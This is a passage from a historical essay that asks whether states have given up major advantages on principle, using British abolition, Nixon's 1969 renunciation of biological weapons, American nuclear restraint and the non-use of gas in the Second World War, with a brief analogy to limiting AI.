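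Many people at the time believed that Britain's growth depended on slavery. Bell-Romero (2025) describes fellows of Cambridge colleges who responded to defeat in America by defending slave owners, arguing that enslavement was the main foundation of Britain's rapid growth. Members of Parliament heard such warnings for two decades and then voted for abolition, which matters more for judging their motives than whether the warnings were correct.

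Some slave owners did gain from the 1807 act, at least on paper. Martins (2026), in *Capital and Coercion*, studies tax records from the Cape Colony in southern Africa. The end of imports drove up the price of slaves there, which may have made owners with many slaves richer. Households went on accumulating slaves for decades, and Martins attributes this more to the slaves' value as assets than to a need for labour. But the owners' gain was a side effect of the act, and their representatives fought it to the end.

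### Did suppression serve the empire?

French and American critics at the time suspected Britain of using the slave trade as an excuse to control the seas. A right to stop and search foreign ships would have been useful to the strongest naval power. A University of Kent blog post calls the navy's seizures "extremely controversial" and warns against oversimplifying them to whitewash Britain's own role in the trade.

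Critics can also cite later events. British officials pressed reluctant African rulers to sign treaties against the slave trade, often with warships nearby. Even History Reclaimed, which defends the British record, accepts that action against slavery sometimes led to imperial rule. *British Empire and the Suppression of the Slave Trade to Brazil* (2018) links the end of the Brazilian slave trade to Britain's turn to free trade and the reorganisation of its empire.

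Kaufmann and Pape answer the charge of self-interest by arguing that Britain gained little from the campaign. Its bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the valuable sea routes and had almost no use except against slavers. Some abolitionists had promised that other trade with Africa would grow, but it didn't. The first acquisition with much economic potential was Lagos, in 1861, when the campaign was nearly over. Some of the stations became useful during the European conquest of Africa in the 1880s, but no one could have foreseen that in 1807. This argument seems right about why the campaign began but is less convincing about its last years, when Britain was already taking territory in the name of suppressing the trade.

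Another suspicion is that Britain wanted its competitors to share its losses. Once it had cut off its own planters' supply of slaves, it had an obvious interest in cutting off everyone else's, and the planters supported aggressive patrols for this reason. By the late 1830s, however, they had almost no political influence, and most other Britons would have paid more for sugar if Cuba and Brazil had run short of slaves. There is also little evidence that ministers worried about losing ground to such weak countries. And this explanation can only account for Britain's actions against other countries' trade, not its original decision to abolish its own.

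### How Britain does on the five tests

Britain clearly passes the first two tests. The slave trade and the sugar it supported were valuable in 1807, even if Kaufmann and Pape overestimate how valuable. They were also fully available to Britain, which was already profiting from them. Few other cases meet the availability test as well, because states more often decline something they have not yet built.

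On the third test, Britain had rivals who could gain, but mostly after it had decided. It abolished the slave trade when the war had removed most of its competitors, and kept to that decision when they came back. Cuba, a Spanish colony, and Brazil then gained the most in sugar, but neither could threaten Britain. The test would have been much harder if a rising France had grown rich on the trade Britain had abandoned.

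The fourth test is whether abolition would have happened without the moral objection. Most politicians who voted for it in 1807 were not Saints, and many wanted to improve their standing with the public. But abolition could do that only because hundreds of thousands of people thought the slave trade was evil. Without that belief, nobody would have had a reason to propose abolition. Principle was therefore necessary, but it also needed a good deal of luck in the balance between the parties. Without that luck, Parliament might have waited many more years.

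Britain also passes the fifth test, with one serious lapse over sugar in 1846. Its ban on its own slave trade stayed in force under every government of the period, including in the years after 1814, when breaking it would have been profitable.

This refutes the claim that a state in competition never gives up a major advantage on principle. But the advantage was commercial, and Britain was unusually secure. It could give up nearly 2% of its income every year and still have the strongest navy in the world.

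## What did the United States give up when it renounced biological weapons?

In November 1969, during the Cold War and the Vietnam War, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops. He did not require the Soviet Union to do the same. Giving up a weapon ought to be harder than giving up a trade, because the state may later face an enemy who kept it. But it is much less clear than in Britain's case that the United States gave up something worth having, so the decision is weaker evidence of principle than it first appears.

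### An arsenal without a purpose

The American programme began in 1942. Two years later Winston Churchill asked the United States for 500,000 anthrax bombs, so that Britain could retaliate if Hitler used germs first, but the war ended before the factory to make them was ready. By the late 1960s the army had a stockpile based on five microbes and two toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Some of these agents could kill people, while others only made them too ill to fight.

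The United States apparently gave up weapons that worked. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the programme, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker describes large trials in the Pacific in 1964. They showed that an attack on a whole city's population was feasible. In Tucker's view, Nixon ended the programme just when it had succeeded, after 25 years of effort.

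American military doctrine gave biological weapons little role. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, wrote that the country had no coherent policy on chemical and biological warfare. The United States had renounced the first use of lethal germs, so it could use them only to retaliate. But the staff thought that retaliation with germs would come too late, because it takes time to detect an attack, launch a response and infect the enemy. Policy on incapacitating agents was vaguer and left the president free to use them first.

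### From Laird's memo to the treaty

The decision began with a memo of 30 April 1969, in which Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for an immediate review because he expected public criticism of chemical and biological weapons to grow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed, and the review began on 28 May. Laird's memo is the earliest of the declassified papers collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001).

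Laird's own department then delayed it. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the official record, Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October. Meanwhile, the United Nations was debating Soviet proposals for a ban, and the American ambassador there warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty without a settled position.

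The president's science advisers had already finished their own study that summer. They recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying materials for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, passed the recommendations on to Kissinger on 22 October and urged him to publicise any such decision widely, because the public had become cynical about government policy on the subject.

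For a meeting on 30 October, the National Security Council staff set out four choices:

| Choice | Staff's view of the political cost | Staff's view of the military value | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the weapons, including lethal ones | "Unacceptable" | Highly doubtful | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only incapacitating weapons | High | None, except perhaps against "third world" forces | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
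| Keep only research, for both attack and defence | High | Doubtful | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep only research for defence | None listed | No weapons needed | Everyone except the Joint Chiefs |

The first choice would also have required larger programmes than the existing ones. Only the last choice would have allowed the United States to support a treaty that Britain had drafted.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, were therefore the only likely dissenters. Their objection deserves some weight because they might have had to fight without the weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger, thought they mainly disliked the precedent. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he joked that they would object to a ban on fly swatters. Meselson was a committed opponent of the weapons and was speaking more than fifty years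 later, but a White House memo from December 1969 supports him. It reports that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to have toxins even though they thought only one, an incapacitating toxin, was worth further research.

The full council met on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision a week later. Under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States renounced all biological warfare, lethal or not, and limited its programme to defensive research. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The memorandum still permitted research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it, and outsiders could not easily tell such research from preparation for an attack.

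Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not mention toxins, so it was unclear whether he had renounced them too or the army could keep them as chemical weapons. According to Meselson, the State Department wanted to renounce all toxins, the Joint Chiefs wanted to renounce none, and Kissinger proposed to allow those made by chemical synthesis and ban those made by living things. In February 1970 Nixon renounced them all.

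Meselson had written a paper for Kissinger on the question, with many pages of military detail. He says Kissinger later told him that only a short section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon. That section quoted a Washington Post editorial that asked how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Kissinger apparently added that nobody cared much about toxins anyway.

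Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 it and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which grew out of the British draft and was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Ingersoll's State Department memo, *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, gives 26 December 1975 as the deadline for destroying anything the treaty banned or converting it to peaceful use.

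### Why Nixon gave them up

The papers most clearly support the explanation that the weapons had little military value. The staff found that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility" and would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Tucker disagrees with part of this and calls Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false". The trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in many conditions, and none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started the global epidemics that Nixon warned of in public.

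But even if biological weapons worked well, a government that could already destroy a city with one missile gained very little from a slower way to kill the people in it. Tucker's objection weakens the staff's claim that germs were unreliable, but not their claim that germs were redundant. In judging motive, what officials believed matters more than whether they were right, because they made a sacrifice only if they thought they were giving up something valuable.

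Some people thought the weapons were useful. In 1964 a retired general who had led the programme claimed that they could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Even the staff conceded that incapacitating germs might help against an unprepared enemy who could not strike back harder, which they thought meant poor countries. This was a realistic possibility, since the United States was fighting a war in a poor country at the time. Nixon did give up that option, though he could have benefited from it only by using germs first and accepting the reaction.

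Protest explains the timing of the decision better than the weapons' military value does, since they were just as redundant in 1965. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. The army was also using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, which drew growing criticism at home and abroad. None of these were biological weapons, but the public and officials tended to group them with biological weapons. Laird complained that the usual term, "chemical and biological warfare", lumped two separate programmes together, and Nixon abolished the term in his memorandum.

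Tucker suggests that Nixon gave up biological weapons partly to deflect criticism of Vietnam, while keeping the chemical weapons that the Pentagon considered more important. The memorandum fits this suggestion closely. It renounces biological weapons, which nobody was using, but exempts herbicides and tear gas, which people were protesting about, from the promise not to use chemical weapons first. It also keeps a stock of lethal chemicals for retaliation. The staff had noted that tear gas made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties, and that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons in Europe.

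Nixon also enjoyed the credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, his predecessor, could never have achieved it. But neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, which suggests neither thought of it as a great sacrifice.

The third explanation is that the United States wanted to stop poorer countries from acquiring a cheap deterrent. Meselson says the idea came to him in 1963, when an officer at Fort Detrick, the main research centre, told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. He concluded that a country with an expensive arsenal should want strategic weapons to stay expensive. Tucker finds a version of this plausible, in which Nixon tried to mislead other countries into thinking biological weapons were not worth the trouble.

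It is a good argument, and Meselson thought it unanswerable, but there is little evidence in the documents that it was decisive. The staff summary mentions that germs were fairly inexpensive and that virtually any industrial nation could make them, but it does not use this as a reason for any of the four choices. Meselson put the argument in his papers for Kissinger, who may have raised it with Nixon in person. If it did persuade Nixon, then he renounced the weapons to protect an American advantage, and the case is very weak evidence that states give up advantages on principle.

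The remaining explanation is moral revulsion. Regis dismisses it as a reason why countries have not used germs in war, because he thinks dying of disease is no worse than dying of a bullet or radiation. Tucker thinks it has mattered a great deal, and points out that people have tried to outlaw poisoned weapons since the Middle Ages. In the American papers, revulsion appears almost entirely as a political drawback. Officials tried to predict how other people would react to germ warfare, and if they felt any disgust themselves, they rarely recorded it.

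Still, this drawback would not have existed if nobody had found the weapons disgusting. British politicians in 1807 also responded to a moral feeling that many of them did not share. But British voters kept supporting abolition after they could see its effects on their trade and taxes, while Americans in 1969 were asking for something the Defense Department was already willing to give.

### What the Soviet Union did

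The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and secretly expanded its own programme, which dated from 1928. It hid much of the new work inside Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that appeared to develop vaccines and other civilian products. The disguise was effective because some of the civilian work was real and needed many of the same scientists and buildings. By most estimates the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, far more than the American one ever did.

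In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any biological weapons programme of the Cold War. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The main breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the existence of the programme, which had violated the treaty for nearly twenty years.

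Many Soviet officials seem to have thought, with some reason, that the Americans were cheating too. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks revelations like this were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme. They may have helped to keep it going, but they came too late to explain why it grew. The permission for research into "offensive aspects" is a better candidate, because a suspicious government could cite it from the beginning.

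Regis calls Nixon's decision naive and "one of the grandest failures in recent political history". The evidence for this view is that the United States disarmed while its main enemy, the Soviet Union, built the largest biological arsenal in history, which might have killed enormous numbers of Americans. Tucker thinks Regis is too harsh, because many more countries would probably have wanted biological weapons if the United States had kept its own.

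The United States was probably not much worse off for renouncing biological weapons. The Soviet programme was dangerous, but keeping American weapons would not have made it less so. They could not protect anyone from infection, and the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation without them. The Soviet programme was also more than forty years old when Nixon made his announcement, so there is little reason to think that keeping the American one would have prevented its growth. The United States may have lost some bargaining power, since it could have offered to destroy its weapons in return for inspections, but the Soviet Union generally refused foreign inspectors in those years.

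### Why it could stop without checking

The convention has no inspection system, so members have to rely on spies, defectors and accidents to find out whether others are keeping their promise not to make biological weapons. American officials knew in 1969 how hard it would be to detect violations. The staff had described the biological threat as "unclear, undefined and undetectable", but every agency except the Joint Chiefs still supported giving up the weapons.

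This was reasonable because the United States had a substitute. In the two-state game, nuclear weapons reduced both what it would lose by restraint and what it would gain by racing. They could deter a Soviet germ attack, and they could already do almost anything that lethal germs could do in a war between the superpowers. The United States could therefore tell that it would manage without germs even if it did not know what the Soviet Union was doing.

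The same review led to a different decision on chemical weapons. Some officials argued that nuclear weapons could also deter a gas attack. But the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department wanted a chemical arsenal, and supporters argued that it would provide an option between fighting with conventional weapons and starting a nuclear war. Because these supporters doubted that nuclear weapons could fully replace chemical ones, Nixon kept lethal chemical weapons but promised not to use them first. The treaty that eventually banned chemical weapons, opened for signature in 1993, included detailed inspections.

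Governments tried to add inspections to the biological treaty. Meselson, who joined one of the American delegations, blames the failure on the drug companies' trade association, which assumed that visits to factories would harm its members. He says the head of Merck, one of the largest drug companies, told him he would have welcomed inspections. The Bush administration gave other reasons when it rejected the draft agreement in July 2001. It doubted that inspections would catch cheats, and worried about commercial secrets and its own defensive research. The last reason is awkward, because the treaty allows defensive research and other countries had cause to wonder what the Americans were doing.

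The United States still publishes its own judgments each year of whether other countries are complying with the convention. The April 2025 report has entries on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (State Department, 2025). According to The Washington Times (2025), the report raises concerns about whether research in Russia, North Korea and Iran complies with the treaty. It also describes Chinese military research on germs and toxins that continued in 2024 and made some use of artificial intelligence. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* quotes a similar finding about China from the previous year's report, which mentioned possible military work on marine toxins.

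The department has made a more serious accusation against Russia. In 2021, in a passage quoted in a bill in the U.S. Congress, it concluded that Russia "maintains an offensive BW program" and is violating the convention. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the report had no conclusive evidence and was "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The Soviet record gives good reason to take the accusation seriously, but the accusation comes from a rival's intelligence agencies, and no international inspectors can check it. An agreement to limit AI could have the same problem if civilian and military work looked alike.

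### A real renunciation of a doubtful weapon

The renunciation easily passes the tests of availability and rivalry, because the United States had the weapons in storage and the Soviet Union was as serious a rival as any state has faced. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after the United States stopped, as the "if we don't, they will" argument predicts, but it gained no clear strategic advantage.

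The United States also kept to its renunciation, apart from the CIA's small stock. It did so after Nixon left office, through the renewed hostility of the early 1980s and, most impressively, after the discovery that the Soviet Union had been cheating on a huge scale. A state that had given up the weapons only in return for Soviet restraint would have had an excuse to start again in 1992. The United States did not, though by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and the weapons were no more useful than before.

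The case is weak evidence that states give up major advantages on principle, because the United States does not seem to have given up much. Only the Joint Chiefs seem to have wanted to keep the weapons, and even they showed little enthusiasm for most of the toxins. The country mainly lost an option against weaker enemies and some insurance against having misjudged germ weapons. Moral disgust probably made the difference in 1969, because without it the programme might have continued out of habit. But it only had to overcome habit and the Joint Chiefs' objections, and nobody knows whether Nixon would have acted on it if his advisers had told him that the country needed the weapons.

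## Have moral limits kept states from using weapons they already had?

A government can also keep a weapon and refuse to use it. This refusal is easier to reverse than destroying a stockpile, but it may demand a greater sacrifice, because it matters most when the country is losing a war and its generals think the weapon would help. Fear of retaliation explains many such refusals, so the best cases for judging whether moral limits mattered are those in which the enemy could not reply in kind, including the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs.

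### The American monopoly and preventive war

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Officials in Washington knew the monopoly would end, and some Americans concluded that the country should fight a preventive war before then, to stop its rival from growing stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's atomic programme before it became dangerous. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

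Gentile, a historian of American air power, writes that the idea of a first strike was widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans held strongly to the ideal of never striking first. Their caution suggests that the ideal had some force, though it also makes it hard to know how many officials supported a first strike.

In 1950 the US government publicly rebuked officials who spoke openly of preventive war. In August Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly favoured starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he boasted that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. President Truman then told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting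 Asset"* (1988–89) that thinking about preventive war was much more common and respectable inside the government than these rebukes suggest.

Preventive war faced strong practical objections. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee how much an atomic air offensive could achieve. As the historian David Holloway recounts, the committee reported in May 1949 that attacking seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the Joint Chiefs wrote this assumption into their emergency war plan. The United States also had to fear retaliation even during its atomic monopoly, because the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe.

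The fullest official discussion of preventive war from this period is in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950. A small group led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, drafted it. They thought the United States still had a marked atomic lead but expected the Soviet Union to be capable of a devastating surprise attack by 1954, which gave the United States a motive to attack while it was still ahead.

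Nitze's group compared four policies: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of strength. They took the case for war seriously, conceding that democracies might never mobilise fully against the Soviet Union unless they were at war. But they estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and expected a long struggle that would wreck Western Europe.

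They also objected on moral grounds. A surprise attack, they wrote, "would be repugnant to many Americans", and the shock of responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a decent international order afterwards. The group concluded that these considerations ruled out an attack unless a Soviet attack was already under way or about to begin. They also wrote that the United States was not prepared even to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

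On paper, Nitze's group treated the moral objection as enough by itself, but they had already decided that the war would go badly, so they never had to choose between their principles and a quick victory. And most of their moral language was about how other people would react, as in the American papers on germ weapons in 1969.

The political scientist Scott Silverstone gives the moral objection more weight. In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), he argues that Americans of this period widely regarded preventive war as illegitimate, and that this helped to keep their leaders from choosing it. Events after the monopoly give his argument some support. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs, so earlier doubts about whether it had enough had weakened. President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo that year whether duty to future generations might require starting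 a war at the best moment. But in 1954 his government formally rejected preventive war. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, had called it "contrary to every principle upon which our nation has been founded", in a memo quoted in Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999). By then, though, the Soviet Union had its own bombs, so prudence as well as principle was again a reason not to attack.

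This is the closest any state has come to declining to exploit a decisive advantage over a serious rival. The case is weak on the second test, availability. In the two-state game, a state that raced alone was sure to collect the prize, but the Joint Chiefs did not think the United States could. The United States also kept trying to increase its lead, and the paper that rejected war called for more bombs and more powerful ones.

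### What stopped the United States in Korea

Many analysts credit deterrence for the absence of nuclear attacks since Nagasaki. An article in War on the Rocks argues that leaders held back during the Cold War because a nuclear attack would clearly have brought nuclear retaliation. According to the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that the United States could safely dominate it. These arguments explain the restraint of the two superpowers well for the period after the late 1950s, when each could destroy the other's cities.

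They do not explain restraint towards countries without nuclear weapons. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Some governments apparently expected such restraint. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation* (Paul 1995) lists five times that non-nuclear states attacked nuclear ones, including China's intervention against American forces in Korea and the Egyptian and Syrian offensives against Israel in 1973.

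Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, though she doesn't claim that it explains most cases. To test this, she examined American decisions in wars where the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Some leaders said that using the bomb was simply wrong. Others saw nothing wrong with it but expected the disgust of voters and allies to outweigh any benefit, which she calls an instrumental effect. Only the first group acted on their own principles, though the second were still responding to other people's, as were the British politicians who voted with the Saints in 1807.

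The taboo did not exist in 1945. Henry Stimson, Truman's Secretary of War, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons" of modern war. In 1950, when Chinese troops drove the Americans back in Korea, officials were much more hesitant. The Joint Chiefs objected on military grounds. They had few bombs to spare from the defence of Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that the bomb would frighten people less if it failed to win the war. But a State Department official also warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman let slip that its use was under consideration, the British prime minister rushed to Washington. Third World officials complained that Americans would use the bomb on Asians but not on Europeans.

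Truman seems to have had a personal moral objection. He later recalled that he could not bring himself to order "the slaughter of 25,000,000" in Chinese cities. When his air force chief reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy a dam on the Yalu River, he refused to use them. These accounts are recollections by Truman and his official Dean Rusk, who both had reason to remember the decision favourably. Truman was unwilling to use the bomb in most circumstances, but he did not rule it out entirely. In April 1951 Ridgway, by then the commander in Korea, received authority to launch an atomic strike in reply to a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea.

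Eisenhower provides better evidence because he disliked the taboo on nuclear weapons. His National Security Council discussed using them seven times in the spring of 1953. He agreed with John Foster Dulles, his Secretary of State, that "somehow or other the tabu" would have to be destroyed. Dulles complained that the country was spending vast sums on weapons it could not use because of world opinion. Both men plainly believed that other people's moral objections were limiting them, and they were not trying to look virtuous, since they were speaking privately to their advisers.

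But Eisenhower did not treat the taboo as decisive. In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks failed. It called for using mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts, then killing them in the open with atomic bombs. China accepted terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald concedes that Chinese forbearance was part of the reason the weapons were not used in 1953, and suggests that the taboo's main effect was delay. Nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan.

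### Vietnam and the Gulf

The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam by a small country that had no nuclear weapons, rather than use its own. Fear of retaliation does not seem to have been the main reason. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that it had mattered "very little, if at all". He thought small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, perhaps with fewer deaths than the war caused.

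Several officials under Kennedy and Johnson opposed using nuclear weapons on principle. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use them first, and that they had agreed. This contradicted official policy, which threatened first use in defence of Europe. In 1997 he insisted that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and that using them was "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". Tannenwald finds his claim about world opinion implausible, but accepts that he thought using them was wrong.

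Her most revealing source is Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist who wanted to use small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. In 1965 he described several hypothetical designs to State Department planners. One would explode over the battlefield but have only conventional effects on the target. In another, the nuclear explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners opposed them all. They evidently objected to any nuclear explosion in war, regardless of where it happened or how many people the weapon would kill.

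Richard Nixon had fewer scruples. In 1969 Henry Kissinger's staff prepared Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam, and a separate secret study examined nuclear strikes on its railways. Nixon cancelled the operation after huge protests against the war that October. Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have refused to use nuclear weapons if he could have done so secretly, though this is speculation. Nixon also worried about his relations with China and the Soviet Union, but his own account stresses the uproar he expected.

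In the 1991 war against Iraq, American leaders hardly considered using nuclear weapons, although Iraq had none. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush decided not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. His government let Iraq think otherwise, a policy Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". When someone asked about small nuclear weapons, White House chief of staff John Sununu reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". By then the taboo against using nuclear weapons had become part of how officials thought about their country, but they gave up very little by keeping to it, since they expected to win easily without them.

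US leaders were still willing to cause great destruction by other means. The bombing of Iraq's electricity and water systems indirectly caused many civilian deaths. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo may even make such methods look more acceptable by comparison. A taboo on one weapon can therefore change a state's methods more than it reduces the number of people killed.

### Was the taboo just good sense?

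Sceptics can accept that officials talked about a taboo and still argue that nuclear weapons would not have helped. Vietnam provides good evidence for their argument. In 1967 four scientists, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, completed a secret Pentagon study of what small nuclear weapons could do there. They concluded that the weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the enemy obtained some too. In 1990 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered a similar study for the Gulf. He wrote in his memoirs that damaging a single Iraqi armoured division would have taken a considerable number of weapons.

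Tannenwald replies that the taboo influenced these military judgments. In Korea, generals who favoured the bomb tended to find suitable targets, while those who opposed it did not. American forces were also badly prepared for nuclear fighting there, partly because Truman had shown little enthusiasm for preparing them. This is a reasonable point about Korea, but treating low military value as a product of the taboo makes it very hard for any evidence to show that the taboo didn't matter.

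Fear of setting a precedent is the more serious rival explanation. A president may think that using one small bomb would be harmless in itself but would encourage other countries to use theirs. On this view, non-use is a convention that benefits everyone, especially a country with big cities and strong conventional forces. This also explains why Cohen's audience rejected an explosion on American soil, because any nuclear use would break the convention. Tannenwald found little evidence of this reasoning during the Korean War, when Dulles and Eisenhower wanted to make the bomb an ordinary weapon. By 1991, concern about precedent was the main material constraint, but she admits it had become hard to separate from the taboo.

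If precedent is the true reason for non-use, then non-use is mostly prudence and the case fails the fourth test. The mixed evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Moral objections contributed to US restraint in Korea and Vietnam in ways that fear of nuclear retaliation could not have, both because officials held those objections themselves and because they feared other people's disgust. There is less evidence that moral objections ever made the United States give up something its leaders thought would win a war. Eisenhower came closest to facing that choice, and his council had approved the bombing plan.

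### What the public would accept

*Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, describes a test of the nuclear taboo in which ordinary Americans read invented news stories about a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria that the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Fewer than one person in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. Press and his colleagues concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judge them mainly by their military usefulness.

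Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) then recreated the 1945 choice between invading and dropping the bomb. People read a mock news article in which Iran, under sanctions for violating a nuclear agreement, attacked an American aircraft carrier. The attack killed 2,403 people, the same number as Pearl Harbor (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). The United States could invade, which was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb to force a surrender. About 60 percent approved of the bombing when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost as many did when it would kill two million. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reports that Sagan was more encouraged by a version that added an equally effective diplomatic option.

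These answers suggest that public attitudes have changed less since 1945 than many people assume. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to Stanford News (2017). Approval later fell, but Japan had become an ally by then, so the decline may be weak evidence of how Americans viewed nuclear weapons in general. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found no firm taboo among the British, French or Israeli public either (*Kettles of Hawks*, 2022).

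Later experiments tested what might change people's minds. In 2025 Sagan and Valentino published a study that gave people arguments on both sides, as they would hear them in a real crisis. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from the Stanford centre that Sagan co-directs, summarises the results. Counterarguments largely cancelled the effects of most messages, but the warning that American use would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies still reduced support for nuclear use. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects. Most people in these studies apparently cared about precedent out of prudence, because they might be the next victims.

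Sagan takes the 2017 results to mean that the public is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering using nuclear weapons in wartime. That may be right, but the experiments cannot show what held past presidents back. Approving of a decision in a survey is easier than making it, and the respondents had no allies to placate. Nixon feared protesters, a determined minority whose views count no more than anyone else's in a survey of average opinion. Leaders may also have stronger scruples than voters. Truman knew that most of the country supported the atomic bombings of 1945, yet by 1950 he had come to abhor the weapon.

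The experiments weaken one version of the taboo argument, the claim that revulsion at nuclear weapons is now so widespread that no democracy could use them. If the restraint depends on a few hundred officials and on activists who can organize mass protests, it could disappear faster than its eighty-year record suggests.

### Gas in the Second World War

Britain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all had chemical weapons, but apart from a few minor or disputed incidents, none of them used gas on the battlefields of Europe between 1939 and 1945. Almost everyone had expected them to, as in the war of 1915–18. The German government was murdering millions of people in gas chambers, so moral scruples cannot explain why it didn't use gas on the battlefield.

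Fear of retaliation could explain much of the record. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used gas in China, and neither Ethiopia nor China could respond in kind. Germany had secretly developed tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but in 1943 one of Hitler's chemical experts told him, wrongly, that the Allies probably had it too. That year President Roosevelt promised that the United States would use gas only if its enemies used it first. This reciprocal restraint kept even a government without scruples from using gas against the Allies.

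But Britain came close to breaking it. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed likely, General John Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard gas on the landing beaches. One of his generals objected that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Although Dill withdrew the proposal, Churchill liked the idea and the army prepared to carry it out, but Germany never invaded.

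In July 1944, with German flying bombs landing on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using poison gas again and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against it because gas would slow the Allied advance in France and invite attacks on British cities. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, saying he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors" at the same time.

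*Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, focuses on the armed forces. It compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, two other practices that governments had hoped to restrain. Both sides could retaliate with either gas or bombers, but only the bombing escalated. Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning each service's settled ideas about how to fight. Air forces believed in bombing. Most armies thought gas was a nuisance that hindered movement, so they neglected it between the wars and were poorly prepared to use it when war began.

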